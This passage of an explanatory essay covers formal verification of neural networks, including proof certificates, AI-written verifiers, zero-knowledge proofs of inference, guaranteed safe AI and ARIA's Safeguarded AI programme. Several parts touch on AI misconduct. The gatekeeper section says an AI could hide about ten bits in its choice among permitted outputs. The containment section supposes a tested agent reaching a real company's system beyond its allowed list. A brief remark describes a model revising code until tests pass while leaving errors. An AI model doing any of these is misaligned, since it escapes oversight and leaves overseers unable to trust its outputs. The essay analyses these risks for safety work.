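The certificate consists of the split into two cases and the multipliers 1, 2, 1 for each case. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums cancel. It needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more reliable, and it doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If rounding leads the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

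Certificates for real networks can be extremely large because they record many intermediate bounds. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, by Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), notes that they use a lot of memory and that a verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations to produce them. The paper proposes proving the property for a simpler network, then proving separately that the result carries over to the original. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced the size of certificates by 37 to 82 per cent on average and the time to check them by 30 to 88 per cent. But probably no method can keep every certificate short because, as with derivations in Łukasiewicz logic, certificates of polynomial size for all true properties would imply that NP = coNP.

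The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and itself used floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a version in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This version lets users trade reliability for speed, for example by accepting parts of a certificate unchecked. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents an Imandra implementation with formal guarantees, including machine-checked proofs of the mathematics behind the algorithm.

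VNN-COMP's organisers hope eventually to require certificates from every tool. This would prevent bugs in a verifier from producing false theorems, but it wouldn't account for the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. The multipliers above prove that T(z) ≤ 1 in exact arithmetic, but they don't prove it for the values a particular processor computes.

### One meaning for execution and proof

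People usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to ONNX and pass the exported file to a verifier. The exported network may behave differently from the one they trained. Some exporters run the program once and record the operations it performs, so they miss any branch that this run doesn't take. Consider a program that returns x if x is positive and −x otherwise. If the exporter runs it on x = 3, it records a program that always returns x. A verifier can then correctly prove that the exported program never returns more than 1 for inputs from −2 to 1, even though the original returns 2 for the input −2.

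Other mismatches are harder to spot. The two programs may pad the edges of an image differently, or one may apply an attention mask along the wrong axis. George and colleagues point out that the certificate is still valid, but for a different computation.

TorchLean avoids some of these conversions because execution, backpropagation and bound propagation all use the same graph inside Lean, so a "convolution" node means the same thing in all three. An array's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects multiplication of arrays with incompatible shapes before the program runs.

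An outside verifier can still do the compute-intensive search. To prove T(z) ≤ 1, it would pass Lean the slope α = ½ from the earlier linear bound. Lean calculates the resulting bound itself, so bugs in the search can't lead to a false theorem.

The proofs don't cover several parts, including the fast GPU kernels. TorchLean includes theorems that the block-by-block form of attention equals the ordinary formula, but these are about the mathematical definitions, not the GPU kernel that computes them. Users also have to trust Lean's proof-checking kernel, the compiler and the hardware. Importing a network from PyTorch can introduce the same errors as exporting one.

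Others had formalised neural networks in a proof assistant before George and colleagues. In 2023, for example, Achim Brucker and Amy Stell built tools for importing networks into Isabelle and proving their properties there. In *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025), Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk used Lean to study two classic designs whose connections form loops. In a Hopfield network, each neuron is either 1 or −1, and the neurons update one at a time until none would change. While writing the proof that this process reaches a stable state, Cipollina and colleagues noticed that it requires a fairness condition on the order of updates, which textbooks omit when they state that the process always stabilises. Without this condition, the updates might never reach a neuron that ought to change, and the network would never become stable.

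The development is about 16,000 lines of Lean. Most of the part about Boltzmann machines, which update at random, can't be run as a program because it relies on Lean's non-constructive real numbers. Its theorems apply to the mathematical model, and someone would have to prove separately that a given implementation matches that model.

### Verifiers and proofs written by AI

Writing verifiers and formal proofs used to require a lot of expert labour, but AI systems now do much of it. A two-person team built Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that it was created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several established methods with a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Vibecheck doesn't appear in the table of incorrect answers. This is encouraging but doesn't prove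 that it is sound, for the same reasons as with any other tool.

In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) use language models to write a smaller component, the abstract transformer, and then prove each one correct. An abstract transformer is a rule for calculating bounds on an operation's output, such as the lines that CROWN places above and below a ReLU, from bounds on its input. It is unrelated to the transformers behind language models.

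One of their examples is the activation function HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays there. CROWN's upper line for ReLUs joins the endpoints of the graph. If a language model reused this rule for HardSigmoid on the range from −4 to 4, the line would run from 0 to 1 and have the value 7/8 at x = 3, where the function is already 1. The rule is therefore unsound, although it looks plausible and passes a test at x = 0.

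Gu and colleagues catch such errors as follows:

1. A language model proposes several rules in a small special-purpose language.
2. A program checks their syntax and types, and a second model repairs mistakes.
3. An SMT solver tries to prove that each rule is sound for all possible input bounds. If a rule is unsound, the solver returns a counterexample.
4. If no rule is sound, the first model receives the least unsound candidate, its counterexample and a score for how far it is from being sound, and tries again.

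The system accepts only rules that the solver has proved sound. Gu and colleagues report finding a sound rule of this type for HardSigmoid, for which the literature had none. They also report that the rules for common operations are about as precise as those written by experts. The solver checks only the rule, not the compiler that turns it into a running program.

Checking becomes more important as bounding rules become easier to write. When an expert spent months on a rule, at least one person had thought carefully about why it was correct. A language model can write a thousand rules faster than a person can read them. If 1 per cent are unsound, the verifier contains ten unsound rules, and every proof that relies on one of them is unreliable. A model that keeps revising its code until the tests pass may also leave the errors that the tests don't cover. A proof checker applies the same standard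 to every proof, whoever wrote it, and can run whenever the model produces something new.

The checker doesn't determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose an AI system accidentally swaps the ends of an input range and states a property for every z that is at least 1 and at most 0. No such z exists, so any property holds, and the checker accepts the proof. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

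### Proving which network ran

Even if a provider has published a correct proof about its network, customers can't see which network answers their questions. The provider could save money by using a smaller model or rounding the weights more coarsely. Zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cryptography, let someone show that a computation took place as claimed without revealing its secret inputs. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) applies them to language models.

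The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string calculated from them. It is infeasible to find different weights that give the same string. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produced it. NanoZK proves each layer separately and includes commitments to the layer's inputs and outputs. The verifier checks every layer's proof and confirms that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. If the provider used other weights for any layer, the check would almost certainly fail.

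Producing the proofs takes far longer than running the model. Wang measured 94 seconds on an ordinary processor for one block of a small transformer that represents each token as 128 numbers. For the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve blocks and uses 768 numbers per token, Wang extrapolates that it would take about 14 minutes on one graphics processor or about two minutes on twelve. The proofs for all twelve blocks would take up only about 83 kilobytes. Wang suggests using the method for audits and important individual decisions, and considers it too slow for live conversation.

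A valid proof shows that a particular network produced the answer, not that the answer is true or safe. A provider that commits to a model that gives dangerous medical advice can still supply a valid proof with every answer. Wang explicitly excludes adversarial inputs, poisoned training data and the training process.

Zero-knowledge proofs could still make a verified property more useful. If a verifier has proved a theorem about the committed weights, the customer knows that it applies to the network that answered. However, NanoZK replaces softmax and other functions with tables of 65,536 values, which slightly changes the network. Wang found that this had almost no effect on the model's ability to predict text, but a theorem about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the changed one. It would be better to verify the version with tables directly. That version calculates with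 whole numbers in a finite field, where addition is associative, so the order of additions can't change the result.

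## What such proofs add to trust in a deployed system

Even a correct proof about exactly the network that runs covers only the numbers that go in and come out. People want to know whether the car stays on the road or the patient avoids an overdose. An argument that gets from one to the other needs these premises:

1. The network satisfies a property P.
2. The surrounding software gives the network inputs that P covers and uses the outputs as the argument assumes.
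3. The physical surroundings behave as they do in some mathematical model.
4. In that model, a system that meets the conditions above never enters an unsafe state.

The system is safe in the sense we have defined if the network has the required property, the reasoning inside the model is correct, the software behaves as intended, and the model matches the system's surroundings. Proofs can establish the first two conditions and often the third, but checking that the model matches the surroundings requires measurement.

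### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, work through the whole argument for a car on a straight road. Let p be its distance from the centre, v its sideways velocity and w the speed of the crosswind. A sensor gives a reading s of the position. At each step these values change as follows:

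- w′ = w + d, where the wind shift d is between −1 and 1
- p′ = p + v + w′
- s′ = p′ + e′, where the sensor error e′ is between −0.25 and 0.25
- v′ = v + c(s′, s), where c is the network

The road extends 3 units to each side, and the claim is that the car never leaves it, however long it drives. The network has to satisfy the following property:

if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

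The network's output must stay within 1.25 of s − 2s′. This is an ordinary query about one network with two inputs, so a solver such as Marabou can handle it.

The rest of the argument is about the car and the wind. Write the network's output as s − 2s′ + r, where |r| < 1.25. If d is now the next wind shift, the next position is

```
p′ + v′ + w′ + d
  =   { v′ = v + s − 2s′ + r }
p′ + (v + w′) + s − 2s′ + r + d
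  =   { v + w′ = p′ − p }
2p′ − p + s − 2s′ + r + d
  =   { s = p + e and s′ = p′ + e′ }
d + e − 2e′ + r
```

The old positions cancel, and what remains is smaller than 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3. The car is therefore still on the road, its next reading is at most 3.25, and the network's property applies again. By induction, the car stays on the road forever, provided it starts in the centre with no wind and no sideways motion.

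The derivation uses only the property of c, so Daggitt and colleagues can split the claim into "this network has the property" and "any function with the property keeps the car on the road". They proved the second part in the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. Tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together can rarely handle more than a few hundred time steps.

Daggitt and colleagues' language, Vehicle, translates a single statement of the property for both the solver and the proof assistant, which avoids copying errors between the two. But the proof assistant does not check the solver's answer. Rocq, for instance, accepts it as an axiom, so a bug in Vehicle or in the solver, Marabou, could make the final theorem false. They plan to import certificates of the kind Marabou can already produce, which would remove much of this risk.

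The theorem also depends on details that neither proof covers. Suppose the network computes s − 2s′ and a single gust raises the wind from 0 to 1. The car moves to position 1, returns to 0 at the next step and stays there. If the software passes the two readings in the wrong order, the same gust takes the car to 1, then 3, then 6, even though the network still satisfies its property. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 instead of 0.25, the bound becomes 3.15, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the car stays on the road.

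The model also lets the wind rise by 1 at every step without limit, and the car's sideways velocity grows to match it, which no real car could do.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues' second case involves a more complicated physical process. A network takes a patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight and current concentration of the antibiotic vancomycin, and outputs the next dose. The safety claim is that the concentration never exceeds a limit.

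The model treats the body as one well-mixed container of volume V. A time t after a dose D, the concentration from that dose is

D·k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) · (exp(−k_e t) − exp(−k_a t)),

where k_a and k_e are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. It peaks when t = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e). With k_a = 1 and k_e = ½ per hour, this is after about 1.4 hours, and the peak is half of D/V.

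Marabou proves that, for all inputs in stated ranges, the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose is within the limit. For example, if the limit is 40 and the current concentration is 15, the new dose can add at most 25. Rocq proves that this condition keeps the concentration within the limit if the doses are far enough apart. When each new dose is given, all the earlier ones have passed their peaks, so their contribution can only fall while the new one rises. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long because it needs derivatives and bounds on exponentials.

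A network that never gives any drug satisfies the theorem, which rules out overdoses but doesn't require the network to cure the infection. The theorem covers only temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees and ages from 18 to 89, so the software would have to refuse a patient with a temperature of 41. Unlike the car example, this one has no allowance for measurement error.

The rates k_a and k_e stay constant in the model. Vancomycin leaves the body mainly through the kidneys and can damage them, so a patient's k_e may fall during treatment and leave more of the drug in the blood than the theorem's limit. The theorem's total also includes only doses the device has given. If a patient starts with some of the drug already in the blood, the true total can exceed the limit even in the model.

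### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes arguments of this kind for much more capable systems. The proposal has three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The verifier can either prove that harm never happens or bound its probability.

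The world model could be a simulator learned from data, a causal model that human experts have audited, or a model formally derived from the laws of physics. The more rigorous kinds give stronger guarantees but are harder to build. Specifications similarly range from a few handwritten rules to a complete account of what people want.

The approach doesn't always need a theorem about the network. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the distance from the centre doubles at each step, steering can reduce it by at most ½, and only a vehicle within ½ of the centre can stay in its lane indefinitely. Suppose a network of unknown quality steers the vehicle, and a small program checks each command before it takes effect. At distance 0.4, the network outputs a command to steer by 0.1. This would take the vehicle to 0.7, so the program rejects the command and a simple backup controller steers by ½ instead,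 which takes the vehicle to 0.3. The proof is about the checking program, the backup and the model of the vehicle, so it holds for any network.

A gatekeeper program that checks an AI's outputs like this can stop harmful actions, but the AI could still misuse its choice among permitted ones. If 1,000 schedules for a power grid all pass the check, the choice of one can carry about ten bits of hidden information. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, so Ammann's fallback is to limit how much information the choice can carry.

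### Whether the world model can be good enough

Critics argue that nobody can model people or living bodies accurately enough for a proof to be useful. Even with a perfect theory of physics, a model would need the starting state of every relevant cell. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone.

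The main reply is that a world model, like the bounds on a network's outputs, can be loose and still sound, meaning that it covers everything that happens. In the crosswind example, the proof works even though the car's position is known only to within 0.25. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must consider.

No pedestrian runs faster than 13 metres per second, so a person standing 26 metres from a car's path can't reach it in less than 2 seconds, whatever they intend. This speed limit is a sound model of a pedestrian. But on a busy street people stand a metre or two from the traffic, and a car that had to rule out every collision under this model could never pass them. Lowering the limit to walking speed would let the car drive, but the model would no longer be sound, because people sometimes run.

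The main disagreement is about this trade-off. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, replied to Ammann that it is "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative enough to be useful here, and called the programme "vaporware". The crosswind theorem is a counterexample to his claim in a simple setting, but it doesn't help with modelling people, whose behaviour has no comparable list of narrow bounds.

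Biology is a harder case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that predicting which DNA sequences are dangerous would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann proposes to overapproximate by checking whether any protein of a virus could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the sequence if so. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. It replaces an impossible simulation of the body with many smaller predictions, but each would need a proved error bound, and Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

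Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, offers a more modest version, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and a proof shows that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. That theorem is much more realistic because it contains no biology. The board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and it may be wrong.

Some objections are to a stronger claim than the paper makes. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, points out that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for uncertainty about the model. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, that lower bound is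 about 92 per cent for a day but only 7 per cent for 30 days. The evidence for the value of ε also has to come from observation.

Another, less convincing reply is that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose, while an attacker needs to predict the outcome of only one plan that works. The AI's knowledge might also be spread through its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

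A world model learned from data still has this problem. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. A planner searches for actions with good predicted results, which can lead it to the rare situations where the predictions are wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a simpler symbolic model alongside the predictive one and measuring the error between them. A verifier could then analyse the symbolic model, though the error may be larger in new situations than in the familiar ones where it was measured.

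Monitoring can help with this, because the system can switch to a backup if observations conflict with the world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee, but the guarantee is conditional on the model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong. The harder problem is that a monitor may detect that a gust is too strong only after the car has left the road.

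Ammann says the approach suits domains that science understands well, such as electrical grids, but concedes that it isn't promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. This narrows the disagreement considerably, but it also means the approach wouldn't apply to the way most people use language models.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest public test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. At its launch, ARIA (2024) hoped to give AI systems the kind of safety assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme's page lists a budget of £59 million.

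ARIA's original plan had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, AI systems trained to use them, and demonstrations in areas such as energy. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the training part. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training to the tools.

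Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised plan, the *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, drops a central political aim of the original: building agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027 and concentrates first on cybersecurity. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. Their targets include code on Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing ones continue.

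These changes move the work towards software, where a world model matters least. A proof that a program never writes outside its allotted memory requires no theory of human behaviour, and engineers have already produced such proofs for a complete operating-system kernel, seL4. ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't prove the critics right about world models. The programme will provide little evidence on that question until the physical projects report results.

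### Containing an AI agent

Containment is a good test of both positions because it combines ordinary software with a network that nobody fully understands. Suppose a company tests an AI agent that can run programs and wants it to reach only a list L of test machines, but the agent reaches a real company's system. How much a proof could have helped depends on the cause.

If the filter between the agent and the internet had a bug, a proof about the filter could have ruled out the failure. The specification is short: for every sequence of requests, the filter allows connections only to machines on L. Like the earlier proof about the payment limit, this one would hold for any agent, provided it covered every route out of the test environment.

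If someone had put the real company's machine on L by mistake, the filter would still have worked as proved. A machine on L might also have passed traffic on to others, which would make the model of the surroundings wrong. People could guard against both errors by checking the list and the connections between machines, but the theorem about the filter assumes that the list and the connections are correct.

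To rule out the failure whether or not the containment holds, we would have to prove a property of the network itself, such as "the agent never tries to go beyond what its instructions authorise". Parts of this property are easy to state, such as a ban on particular commands or addresses. But an instruction to test a server's security may leave it unclear whether the database behind the server is included, and the answer can depend on a contract the agent has never seen. As with harm and honesty, nobody has a definition of authorisation that covers such cases. Even if we had one, no existing verifier could prove the property for a large language model.

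Proponents are right that a proof about an agent's container can add something testing cannot, because the agent may find a request that no tester thought of. But as critics point out, the theorem would cover only the container, and only if its assumptions hold, so making the agent itself behave well remains a separate goal.

### Proof as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently risky AI should have to provide one with quantitative guarantees, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do. For the car in the crosswind, the argument might rest on evidence like this:

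| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network has its property | Proof by a solver | A bug in the solver, or rounding |
| The software passes the readings in the right order | Proof or tests of the code | A later change to the code |
| The sensor error is at most 0.25 | Calibration and monitoring | Dirt on the sensor |
| The wind shift is at most 1 | Weather records | An unusually strong gust |
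| Staying on the road is enough | Human judgement | A fallen tree on the road |

Proof is the best evidence for the first claim, but it can't replace the weather records. A safety case also needs an estimate of how often each assumption fails, and the risk may depend almost entirely on the least reliable one. If the wind assumption fails once in 10,000 journeys, reducing the chance of a solver bug from one in a million to one in a billion makes almost no difference to the chance of an accident.

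Statistical evidence from the whole system covers faults that nobody thought to model, but it takes a lot of data. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles without a test driver having to intervene would show that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. As with the random texts discussed earlier, 95 per cent confidence requires about three million miles without a failure.

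Such figures also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars. That change would also undermine a proof whose world model assumes the old behaviour. Deliberate attacks are another problem. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

Combining safeguards can reduce risk, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. If two obstacle detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if a tenth of the first detector's misses happen in fog that also blinds the second, both miss at least one in 10,000. Testing the detectors in fog might reveal this shared weakness, but a proof that each detector's software is correct would not.

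People who did not do the verification must also be able to judge it. A regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question, and Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. Reviewing the specifications and assumptions requires expertise. For example, to find the gap in the antibiotic theorem, a reviewer has to notice that its total leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood.
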